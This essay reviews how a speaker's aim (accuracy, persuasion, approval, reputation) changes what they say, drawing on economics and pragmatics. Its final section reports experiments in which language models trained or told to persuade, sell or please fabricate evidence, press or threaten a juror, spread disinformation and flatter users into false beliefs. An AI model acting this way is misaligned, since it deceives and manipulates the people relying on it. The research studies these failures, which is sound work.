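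A speaker aiming at persuasion may be vague when the precise figure is unflattering. A manufacturer whose device worked in 99% of tests will print the figure, while one whose device worked in 60% may prefer "worked in most of our tests". Milgrom notes that a buyer who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard might infer that it does not exceed it by much. A speaker aiming at accuracy can also be vague, if he does not know the figure or the listener does not need it, but his vagueness should not depend on whether the figure is flattering.

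In the last pattern, the speaker fixes the conclusion before choosing the evidence. In *The Bottom Line* (2007), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Signs such as a blue stamp make a box more or less likely to hold the diamond. A clever arguer offers his services to the highest bidder, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper, "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" He then fills the space above with signs that favour box B. A curious inquirer would list the signs before writing a conclusion.

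The two sheets might look the same, but the inquirer's conclusion depends on the signs, while the arguer's depends only on which owner bid more. New evidence may change the arguments on the arguer's sheet but not his conclusion, so his conclusion is no better as evidence than the recommendation of the waiter who has to get rid of the fish.

Persuaders sometimes concede a point when their audience is sceptical or when they want it to believe them again later. The prosecutor's investigation clears 40 of every 100 defendants because the judge would not otherwise convict the other 60. The leader who needs the firm's trust has to let the bank deliver bad news. A conclusion that never changes is therefore good evidence that a speaker aims to persuade, but one that sometimes changes is weaker evidence that the speaker aims to be accurate.

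### Is it enough to check the argument?

Some people would object that a speaker's motives are irrelevant. An argument is sound or unsound no matter who makes it, so a listener should check the premises and reasoning, and attacking the speaker instead is the *ad hominem* fallacy.

A speaker's motive doesn't matter when judging a mathematical proof, because everything needed to judge it is on the page. A proof written for money is as good as any other. The motive doesn't matter either if the listener can gather the evidence herself. Yudkowsky points out in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) that someone who can inspect a sealed box for signs of what is inside can add up those signs without the arguer's help. The motive does matter when the listener knows only what the speaker has told her.

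The essay illustrates this with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time, with both equally probable at the start. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The listener checks a video of those three flips and confirms that this is true. What she should believe about the coin still depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report:

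| How he chose the flips | Odds that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| He had decided in advance to report flips 4, 6 and 9 | 8 : 1 |
| He reported every head | 1 : 16 |
| He picked three of the heads, as he would have whenever there were at least three | 1.4 : 1 |

The first two cases are Yudkowsky's. In the second, the other seven flips must have been tails, so the odds are 2³/2⁷. The third is a persuader who, like Milgrom's salesman, can report only three facts. He would find at least three heads in 99.7% of cases if the coin favours heads and in 70% if it does not, a ratio of about 1.4. With a hundred flips, he would almost always find three heads with either coin, so his report would give almost no evidence about which coin it was.

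So a listener who checks every statement but ignores the speaker's motive will arrive at 8:1 in all three cases. She has the facts right but treats them as a random sample when the speaker chose them, and checking the facts will not correct that mistake.

The objection does rightly warn against treating a persuader's motive as evidence that his conclusion is false. In the third case, the odds still lean slightly towards heads, and a listener who decided they favoured tails because someone had argued for heads would be wrong. The speaker's motive matters because it helps the listener estimate what he left out. If his best argument is weak, she may infer that he had nothing better, an effect that Barnett and colleagues studied. If she can get the rest of the record, she no longer needs to know his motive.

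### Hearing the other side

A listener can get the rest of the record from a second speaker with the opposite aim. If one advocate reports all the heads and another reports all the tails, she has all ten flips and can count them to reach 1:16 without thinking about anyone's motives. Courts with a lawyer on each side rely on something like this.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when a listener who can verify what she is told can rely on persuaders. If the persuaders' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or eliminate her need to know the subject or to reason about their strategies. If she is sophisticated and well informed, including about what the persuaders want, she may not need competition, because unravelling can make a single persuader reveal the truth. But competition is not generally enough for a naive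 or ill-informed listener. In some settings, she needs both competing speakers and scepticism.

Two opposed persuaders can leave a listener uninformed even when both tell the truth. Suppose each advocate in the coin case has time to report only three flips. One reports three heads and the other reports three tails, so the listener learns that there were at least three of each. By symmetry, this is equally probable with either coin, so the odds stay at 1:1, although the full record might have shown which coin was flipped. Persuaders who disagree about one thing may also share an interest in hiding another. For example, two airlines that compete over which is safer will both keep quiet about a fault in the aircraft they both fly. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, senders reveal more when there are other senders in some economic settings and less in others.

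A second adviser may not help a listener who cannot verify anything the advisers say. Minozzi and Woon had people make decisions after cheap talk from either one or two advisers, and varied the size and direction of the advisers' biases. The advisers' messages differed between conditions, but the decision makers did no better with two advisers than with one, even when the two had opposite biases.

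## What does a speaker aiming at approval or reputation say?

Some speakers want the audience's good opinion for its own sake, whereas a persuader cares about it only as far as it helps his case. Speakers who want approval may want the listener to feel flattered, or to think them kind, fair-minded, clever or loyal, and they say different things depending on which of these they want.

### Being kind about a bad poem

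Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how it was. Ann knows a lot about poetry and thinks it was awful. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, model her reply by giving the speaker in the Rational Speech Act framework three goals. The poem deserves between zero and three hearts, and only Ann knows how many. The utility of a reply is

U = ω₁ · U(inform) + ω₂ · U(kind) + ω₃ · U(present) − cost,

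where the weights add up to 1 and longer replies cost more.

- U(inform) is the logarithm of the probability that Bob, after the reply, gives to the true number of hearts.
- U(kind) is the number of hearts Bob then expects, whatever the poem deserves.
- U(present) is the logarithm of the probability Bob gives to Ann's having the mix of honesty and kindness that she wants him to see in her.

Bob knows that people can be honest, kind or a bit of both, so he draws conclusions about Ann as well as about the poem. If she says "It was terrible", the poem was probably terrible and she probably wasn't trying to be kind. "It was amazing" is harder to interpret, because a kind speaker might say it about any poem.

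Suppose the poem deserves no hearts, and Bob would react like this (the numbers are invented):

| Ann's reply | Bob's probability of zero hearts | Hearts Bob expects | Bob's probability that Ann is both honest and kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| "It wasn't terrible" | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| "It was amazing" | 0.02 | 2.8 | 0.10 |

If Ann cares only about informing Bob and being kind, with weights of 0.54 and 0.46, the replies score −0.03, −0.55 and −0.82 before costs, so the blunt reply is best. If she has all three goals, with weights of 0.36, 0.11 and 0.54, they score −1.68, −1.16 and −2.34, so "It wasn't terrible" is best. That reply shows that she was trying to inform Bob and be kind, even though it doesn't inform him well or please him much. Yoon and colleagues estimated both sets of weights for speakers told to be honest and kind.

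The estimates come from an experiment with 202 people in the United States. Each read 12 scenarios like Bob's, one for each combination of the four ratings and three goals for the speaker: to give accurate and informative feedback, to make the listener feel good, or to do both. Participants chose what the speaker would most probably say by combining "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". The instructions did not mention how the speaker wanted to appear.

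When the work was bad, participants chose replies beginning "It wasn't" more often for speakers with both goals than for speakers with only one. For work that deserved zero hearts, they favoured "It wasn't terrible" and "It wasn't bad", which are literally false but leave room for a higher rating. "It wasn't amazing" would have been vague and true, but it suggests a rating of zero or one.

Only the model with all three goals reproduced this preference. It explained 97% of the variance in people's choices and the next best model explained 96%, but a comparison that also penalises flexible models favoured it by a factor of at least 50,000. The estimated weights were:

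| Speaker's instructions | Inform | Be kind | Present oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Be kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Be both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

Self-presentation has the largest weight in every row, even for speakers who only had to be informative. The model also implies that someone who wants to *look* honest will be harsher than someone who is merely honest, because nobody can mistake a harsh remark for kindness. Yoon and colleagues suggest that a group could become overly critical this way.

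The participants chose from a short list what they thought someone else would say, and the model's weights were fitted to those choices. Some politeness may also be habit. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* describes an experiment with an artificial language in which speakers favoured the form that brought them more success but still shifted towards forms they had recently seen others use.

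### An adviser who must not look biased

A speaker can need a good reputation even if she does not care about being liked. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) imagines a social scientist advising a policy maker. She is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think she is more likely to be racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend a policy she believes is bad so that he will listen to her later.

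Another of Morris's examples, a financial adviser, is easier to quantify. An asset is equally likely to do well or badly, and the adviser has private information that is right three times out of four. The investor thinks she is equally likely to be unbiased and want what is best for him, or to be offloading the asset and want him to buy as much as possible. He hears her advice, invests, sees how the asset does, and later consults her about another one.

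Suppose an unbiased adviser would tell the truth and a biased one would always say "buy". Bayes' rule then gives the investor's opinion of her:

| Advice | How the asset does | Probability that she is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 50% |
| "Buy" | Well | 43% |
| "Buy" | Badly | 20% |
| "Don't buy" | Well or badly | 100% |

An unbiased adviser with good news about an asset must choose between helping the investor now and being believed next time. Saying "buy" damages her reputation even when she turns out to be right, because biased advisers say it more often. If the current and later decisions matter equally to a biased adviser, Morris's formulas imply that an unbiased one will no longer always tell the truth once the later decision matters to her more than about twelve times as much as the current one.

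Morris proves that if the later decision is important enough, the investor learns nothing about the asset or the adviser from her current advice. The more often unbiased advisers say "don't buy" for the sake of their reputations, the less the investor can learn from those words. Biased advisers also have less reason to say "buy", since he won't believe them and saying it hurts their reputations more.

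The unbiased adviser wanted only good decisions, both now and later. An observer who saw her repeat the acceptable opinion when she believed otherwise might have wrongly concluded that she wanted to be liked.

The argument holds only if the investor knows which way a biased adviser would lean, and the adviser has fallible information and cannot prove what it was. If the adviser could prove it afterwards, concern for her reputation could keep her honest. Reputation can also lead biased advisers to give less biased advice, and it can help the investor learn whom to trust. A speaker who voices an unpopular opinion may still care about reputation. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) finds circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take a politically incorrect position because it is good for their reputation.

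### A forecaster who wants to look able

Professional forecasters have to worry about looking ignorant. Suppose the consensus is that the economy will grow by 2% next year, while a forecaster's own research points to 6%. She considers the two equally reliable, so her honest forecast is 4%. Clients who expect honesty can work back from her 4% to the 6%. Since she expects growth of 4%, she expects her research to look two percentage points too high.

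If she says 3% instead, the same clients will infer that her research pointed to 4%, which is exactly the growth she expects. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004) show in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* that a forecaster who wants to seem well informed will shift her forecasts towards the consensus in this way, as long as her clients assume they are honest.

Clients who know she shades her forecasts will correct for it, and then 3% no longer has the effect she wanted. As with the roofer, exact figures stop being credible. In equilibrium she can credibly convey which direction her research points but not how far, so her forecasts are less precise than honest ones, though they are not shaded.

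A forecaster who wants to come first has the opposite incentive, to exaggerate how far she differs from the consensus. Suppose everyone whose forecast is exactly right shares a prize. The honest 4% gives her the best chance of being right, but rivals' forecasts cluster around the consensus of 2%, so she would share the prize with many of them. Moving slightly further from 2% barely reduces her chance of winning but noticeably reduces the number of people she would share with. In *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2012) derive a formula for a contest with very many forecasters, under which she would say about 4.5%. In their full model, all forecasters have the same mix of concern for reputation and winning. They all shade toward the consensus if the reputation incentive is stronger, and all exaggerate if the incentive to win is stronger. When the two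 incentives exactly cancel, the forecasts are honest.

A contest can also reward analysts for shading their forecasts toward what the public already expects. In *Under-Weighting of Private Information by Top Analysts*, Aharoni, Einhorn and Zeng consider two analysts who care only about beating each other. One has good news about a company and thinks her rival probably has none. A rival without news will stay fairly close to the public expectation, so she can beat him with a forecast only a little above it. If she is averse to risk, she may prefer this to a bolder forecast that would serve her better against a rival with the same news. So an observer cannot conclude from shading that an analyst is weak or timid.

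### What forecasters do in practice

Forecast errors are a better test of herding than the similarity of forecasts, because honest forecasters with little information of their own will also stay close to the consensus. If forecasters exaggerate their differences from the consensus, forecasts above it tend to be too high and those below it too low. Shading forecasts toward the consensus produces the opposite pattern, and honest forecasters who use their information well produce neither.

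Marinovic and colleagues analysed 1,318 forecasts of US economic growth from *Business Week*'s annual surveys between 1972 and 2004. They estimated that forecasters gave their private information a weight of 0.27, when honest forecasters would have given it 0.13. One would expect this of people competing for first place, but also, as Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge, of people who aim at accuracy but overrate their own research. Two of the earlier studies they review found that financial analysts exaggerate, but others found that less experienced analysts stay closer to the consensus, perhaps because they still have a reputation to earn.

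In *Biased Surveys*, Gemmi and Valchev (2023) compared forecasters with different incentives. They first looked at a quarterly survey of about 40 professional forecasters in the United States. These forecasters overreacted to private information and underreacted to public information. They underreacted even more to the previous survey's average forecast than to other public news, as one would expect of people trying to differ from each other. The survey is anonymous, but participants generally submit the same forecasts they publish under their own names.

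Gemmi and Valchev then ran the same test on the Federal Reserve's forecasts of the same variables. The Fed makes these for its own use and releases them only five years later, so its forecasters have little to gain from standing out. They found neither kind of bias in the Fed's forecasts. The Fed may differ from commercial forecasters in other ways, such as its resources, but this comparison is better evidence about objectives than the *Business Week* figures alone because it includes a group without the incentive to compete.

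Competition made individual forecasts worse but improved their average. Forecasters exaggerated their private information, but much of it was noise that cancelled out in the average. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that the average was 30% to 100% more precise than if everyone had reported honestly.

Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao (2026), in *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking*, studied analysts who forecast both the earnings and the capital spending of the same companies between 2007 and 2025. In response to news, the analysts revised their earnings forecasts too little and their capital spending forecasts too much. A desire to stay close to the consensus could explain only the first. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that analysts do want to conform, but also like to believe that their information is good, and indulge this belief more when it does them less harm. Earnings become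 known sooner than capital spending and count for more in an analyst's evaluation. If this explanation is right, an observer who looked only at capital spending forecasts would think the analysts bold and miss their wish to conform.

Laboratory experiments can control what the speaker wants. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani gave participants a reason to seem well informed to an evaluator who would later learn the truth. Participants were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, though some of their behaviour did not fit the theory.

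### Statements that show allegiance

The social scientist's problem was that people would infer what kind of person she was from her opinion on one policy. Morris builds on the economist Glenn Loury's argument about how this happens in communities. The people most faithful to a community's values are usually also the ones who most want to stay in good standing. If the community excludes people who say offensive things, anyone who still says them is probably less faithful than the rest. Once listeners reason this way, people can show loyalty by repeating the approved statement, whether or not it is true.

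An informal scheme called *simulacra levels* also describes statements of this kind. Benjamin Hoffman's *Simulacra and Subjectivity* develops it from earlier work with Jessica Taylor, which drew on the French theorist Jean Baudrillard, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz later applied it to public statements about Covid-19. Its users often illustrate it with the sentence "There's a lion across the river":

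| Level | What the speaker is doing | What would change the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reporting a lion | There being no lion |
| 2 | Keeping others from crossing, perhaps to hoard the food there | Wanting them to cross |
| 3 | Showing that she belongs with the people who don't cross | Her group's changing its mind |
| 4 | Taking the position that now benefits her most socially | Another position's becoming more popular |

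The first two levels correspond roughly to accuracy and persuasion, and the other two are forms of approval-seeking. According to Hoffman, people at level 3 confuse arguments about whether the statement is true with arguments about what the group should do, and regard someone who merely wants to check for a lion as naive or irresponsible. If so, evidence about lions would have little effect on what these speakers say, and they would change their minds when their group does.

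Researchers could test these predictions, but people have mostly used the scheme to interpret statements after the fact. One reviewer of Hoffman's essay complained that the scheme had rarely helped him predict what speakers would do, and wanted more attempts to prove it wrong. *Simulacra Levels Summary* notes that published definitions of levels 3 and 4 disagree. In some, a speaker at level 3 describes the social world, and in others she tries to change it. Two observers could therefore assign the same remark to different levels, which makes the scheme more useful for suggesting possible motives than for measuring them.

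### Telling approval from persuasion

Ann's wish to be kind resembles a persuader's objective, since she wants Bob to believe his poem was good whether or not it was. But she wants this because Bob would like to hear it. If his rival asked about the same poem, kindness might call for the opposite answer. An approval-seeker's best answer therefore depends on who is asking, whereas a persuader wants every audience to believe the same thing.

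Suppose the reviewer whose device works in 60% of trials speaks to two groups, one that loves the device and one that hates it:

| Reviewer's objective | To its fans | To its critics |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "It works 60% of the time" | "It works 60% of the time" |
| Persuasion | "Buy it. It worked perfectly today" | "Buy it. I had doubts too, but it comes with a guarantee" |
| Approval | "It's a wonderful device" | "I never trusted it either" |

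An approval-seeker changes his conclusion to suit the audience, while a persuader changes only his arguments. To tell them apart, an observer needs to compare what the speaker tells different audiences in answer to the same question, since an accurate speaker may also tell two audiences different things if they have different decisions to make.

Average forecast errors can reveal a similar difference without a second audience. In the main model of Marinovic and colleagues, forecasters who want to seem able or to win a contest err towards or away from the consensus. Their own information is sometimes above the consensus and sometimes below it, so their errors average zero. If the market rewards optimism, as when an analyst's bank wants business from the company she covers, her forecasts will be too high on average. The *Business Week* forecasts were half a percentage point too low on average,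 but with only 33 years of outcomes, that gap could be due to chance.

Some speakers do not fit the pattern in which approval-seekers change position with the audience and persuaders do not. A politician who promises each town what it wants to hear may still have the persuader's aim of getting every audience to take one action, in this case voting. Morris's adviser wants a reputation for being unbiased, which she could lose by telling each client something different. An employee with only one manager to please may defend the same position for years, as a persuader would, until a new manager arrives with different opinions.

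## How do an AI system's statements change when it is trained to persuade, sell or please?

Researchers can test predictions like these on an AI system because they can change its objective and keep everything else the same. They can instruct a model to persuade, pick the most persuasive of its draft replies, or train it on statements that persuaded an audience. In most of these experiments the model's statements became less accurate, though by widely varying amounts, and in one case researchers disagree about the cause.

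### Arguing about politics

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. In it, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom held text conversations with 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers measured persuasion as the difference between their final ratings and a control group's.

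Another model, with access to web search, checked 466,769 of the claims and rated 81% of them accurate (a score above 50 out of 100). Professional fact-checkers gave similar scores to a sample of the claims. So models told to persuade still made mostly true claims.

To optimize more strongly for persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn the speaking model generated at least 12 replies, and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted effect. The speaking model stayed the same, so the objective operated through the selection of replies, as it did when the publisher closed unpopular newsletters.

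This selection made two versions of Llama, an open model from Meta, 2.32 points more persuasive and lowered the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.22 percentage points. Training the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations instead raised their accuracy by 4.89 percentage points and their persuasiveness by only 0.26 points, a gain that could be due to chance. Models from commercial developers became just 0.63 points more persuasive on average with the selection, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

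The selection seems to have reduced accuracy by favouring replies with more claims. The number of checkable claims in a conversation, its *information density*, was the best predictor of persuasion in the study. Each extra claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. Of eight strategies that the models were told to use, supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving people 27% further than an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals did worse than that simple instruction.

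When told to use information, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. Otherwise, it made under 10, and 78% were accurate. These figures imply that conversations with the instruction contained at least twice as many true claims and about four times as many false ones.

The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims, rather than a cause of persuasion. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to fabricate information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the total number of claims was taken into account. If the errors are a by-product, an observer may be able to detect a persuasion objective from the amount of argument before finding any lies.

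### Quantity against skill

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested whether quantity also explains how AI compares with skilled people. Four experiments with 6,923 participants compared AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a control conversation, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did.

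The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. It then did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place.

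Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, which suggests that false claims also helped persuade people. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. These participants are close to the credulous listener in the theory, who gives a persuader no reason to avoid falsehoods.

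However, the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. By the study's figures, the coached debaters were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI but made only about five checkable claims per conversation, fewer than half as many. The experiment also changed the length and speed of the AI's messages together, so it did not isolate the effect of claims.

### Convincing a juror

In an open political argument, a fact-checker can tell that a claim is false but can't easily tell whether the speaker made it up. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, solved this problem by giving the speaker a complete, fixed list of the evidence in each case. They used 1,221 criminal cases heard at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. A small language model played the prosecutor and had three turns to argue for conviction before a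 juror, played by a larger model. The prosecutor was supposed to use only the listed evidence, so any other evidence it cited counted as a fabrication.

After each turn the juror stated its probability of convicting. The prosecutor's reward was

final probability − starting probability,

plus a small bonus for putting its answer in the right format. Nothing in the reward depended on whether the argument was true. A neutral juror started at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1.

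Wei and colleagues trained two versions of the open model Qwen3, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, as prosecutors. Before training, the models raised the stubborn juror's probability by 0.49 and 0.37 respectively. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 0.86, out of a possible 0.90. Fabrications rose from about one per case to more than six, or two per message. After training against a neutral juror, 73% of cases contained at least one fabrication, compared with nearly all cases for the stubborn juror. A speaker with the same objective may therefore fabricate more when its audience is more sceptical, at least if that audience cannot detect the fabrications.

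The trained models also fabricated more in two settings that were not in their training, one where a seller persuades a buyer to view a house and one where a nutritionist advises a patient.

To see what the reward had favoured, Wei and colleagues sorted persuasive moves into 42 strategies and classed 11 of them as misaligned. Some of the 11 distort the facts, for example by inventing or misrepresenting evidence. Others are coercive, such as threatening the juror or pressing it to change its mind ("I urge you to update your belief"). They then examined 8,800 games, adjusting for cases and instructions that make conviction easier. The strategies associated with the largest changes in the juror's belief included misrepresentation, pressure and fabrication, but also logical argument and *anchoring*, which sets a reference point for later judgements. The reward favoured all effective strategies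 equally, honest or not, and the models drifted towards whichever ones they found most easily.

Fabrication was associated with greater persuasion in this experiment, whereas in the political conversations, telling the model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive. One possible reason is that the prosecutor had only a few true things to say and, after using them, could add more only by inventing evidence. A model arguing about housing policy can always find another fact. The result may also depend on the juror, which was a language model. Human jurors might not go from 10% to 96% after three messages.

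### Did the prosecutor know it was making things up?

A model that makes up claims while acting as a prosecutor might be lying, or it might have lost track of what was in the evidence. Wei and colleagues tried to tell these apart by showing the model the claims it had made up and asking whether they were true. One case concerned Francis Smith, charged with murdering Thomas Millwood in 1804 during a panic about a ghost in Hammersmith. The claim they tested was that no one had reported seeing a ghost on the night of the killing.

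They asked the model about the claim in two ways. In the direct version, they showed it the case and the evidence outside the game and asked whether the claim was true. In the other, they replayed the trial to just before the fabrication, and a judge interrupted to demand a truthful answer for the court record. They classed the fabrication as deception if the model recognised the claim as false, and as hallucination if it accepted the claim as true.

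Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise than earlier ones, which suggests that they had become more blatant. But models from later in training were worse at recognising any given set of fabrications. The models also made more mistakes when the judge asked the question than when they were asked it outside the game.

Wei and colleagues take the last result as a sign that pressure makes a model hallucinate more. But a prosecutor that is lying to the juror might also lie to the judge, and its answer would then look like an honest mistake. The direct question gives better evidence but, like Ren and colleagues' neutral questions, it works only if the model's objective does not shape the answer.

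Another of their experiments suggests that ignorance was not the main problem. Alongside the training in persuasion, they trained the models to spot fabrications. The models became almost perfect at this but still used about as many misaligned strategies as before. Because they behaved much the same whether or not they could tell that a claim was false, they resemble Stokke and Fallis's umbrella seller more than someone who is honestly mistaken.

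### Selling, campaigning and posting

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models compete for an audience, unlike the prosecutor, who had one juror to win over and no rivals. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different life stories, who compared two messages at a time, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that the majority preferred. In the more successful of their two methods, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

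They tested the trained models on 1,024 new items per task. GPT-4o looked for misrepresentation in the sales pitches and disinformation in the other messages. The results for the more successful method were:

| Task and model | Wins against its untrained version | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
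| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Some of the deceptions were small. A sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. A post about a bombing in Quetta gave the death toll as 80 instead of at least 78. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful.

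The study's summary gives the increases as relative figures, which make some of them sound larger than they are. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing, for example, is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from roughly 23 pitches in 1,024 to 27. When El and Zou had GPT-4o check the *untrained* pitches three times, its results varied by more than that. The summary pairs the 14% figure with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from the other training method. The 189% rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49, is much firmer. Llama's posts won more often after training but contained less disinformation, so competition does not always favour falsehood.

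The results also depended on the simulated audience. When El and Zou replaced the life stories with demographic profiles, training still increased misrepresentation in sales and populist language in campaigns, but on average it no longer increased disinformation in elections. In the only test with real people, which concerned sales, participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch to the original in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), almost the same rate as the simulated customers. This supports using simulated customers to measure appeal, but it does not show that real customers, who can return a misdescribed product, would keep rewarding the same pitches.

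### Sounding warm

Developers also train models to be pleasant to talk to. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing the content or facts. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared them with the original models on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

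The warm models made more errors on all four kinds of question. The increase averaged 7.4 percentage points and ranged from 4.9 for general knowledge to 8.6 for medicine. The study's headline figure is higher, at 10 to 30 percentage points. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) repeats it correctly. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), in their own summary for the Oxford Internet Institute, instead write that warm chatbots are up to 30% less accurate, which is a different quantity. If a model's error rate rises from 10% to 20%, the increase is 10 percentage points, but the model makes 100% more errors and gives 11% fewer right answers. Relative to the original error rates, the average increase in the study was 60%.

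In an example from the University of Oxford, a user asks whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model replied that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm model invited the user to explore an "intriguing piece of history" and said that many people believe he escaped.

The warm models' errors varied with the user as one would expect from a speaker seeking approval, although their training favoured only a warm style and did not reward approval or agreement. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap in errors between warm and original models widened to 11.9 percentage points. The warm models were also about 40% more likely than the originals to agree when a user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and this effect was strongest when the user expressed sadness. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that in human writing a warm style often goes together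 with softening hard truths, and that a model learning one picks up the other. An observer could easily mistake such a side effect of training for its target, as with the models that learned to follow hints in arithmetic.

Any training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models scored about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on knowledge. These results are good evidence that tone mattered, although cold replies may differ from warm ones in other ways too.

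A newer study disputes the explanation. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, rebuilt the training set on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and added a control that the first study lacked: models trained on the *original* replies, with no change of tone. These are the shares of questions that three models answered correctly, first on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and then on general knowledge (TriviaQA):

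| Test and model | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions, Llama | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| Misconceptions, Qwen | 82% | 73% | 76% |
| Misconceptions, DeepSeek | 73% | 70% | 71% |
| General knowledge, Llama | 66% | 64% | 60% |
| General knowledge, Qwen | 54% | 49% | 45% |
| General knowledge, DeepSeek | 49% | 35% | 44% |

In four of the six rows, the warm replies did no more harm than the original ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage came mostly from training on long, chatty conversations and then testing on short factual questions. When they used a smaller training set that resembled the test questions, even uniformly warm replies did not change Llama's scores on either test.

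Shi and colleagues' results do not rule out harm from warmth. On MASK, Ren and colleagues' test of honesty, the model trained on the smaller set with uniformly warm replies scored lower than the one whose tone suited the task, for all three model families: 27% against 42% for Llama, 22% against 51% for Qwen, and 55% against 62% for DeepSeek. Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test could hardly have shown harm from warmth, because the untrained Llama already sided with the user about 96% of the time. Their disagreement with Ibrahim and colleagues is therefore mainly about factual errors. Training on the conversations alone does not easily explain the results for Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models, and warmth alone does not easily explain those for Shi and colleagues' models trained on the original replies. The two studies used different models and different amounts of data, which may account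 for some of the conflict.

### Making a persuader stick to the truth

If an objective can make a model less accurate, adding accuracy to its instructions might reverse the effect. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that had instructions to argue either for it or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The first three experiments used GPT-4o, and belief ran from 0 to 100:

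| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for | Change in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the model was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at refuting them. The instruction cut its power to promote them by almost two-thirds but left its power to refute them nearly unchanged. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of cases in which the model failed to argue for the theory as it was told to, often because it began to set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations.

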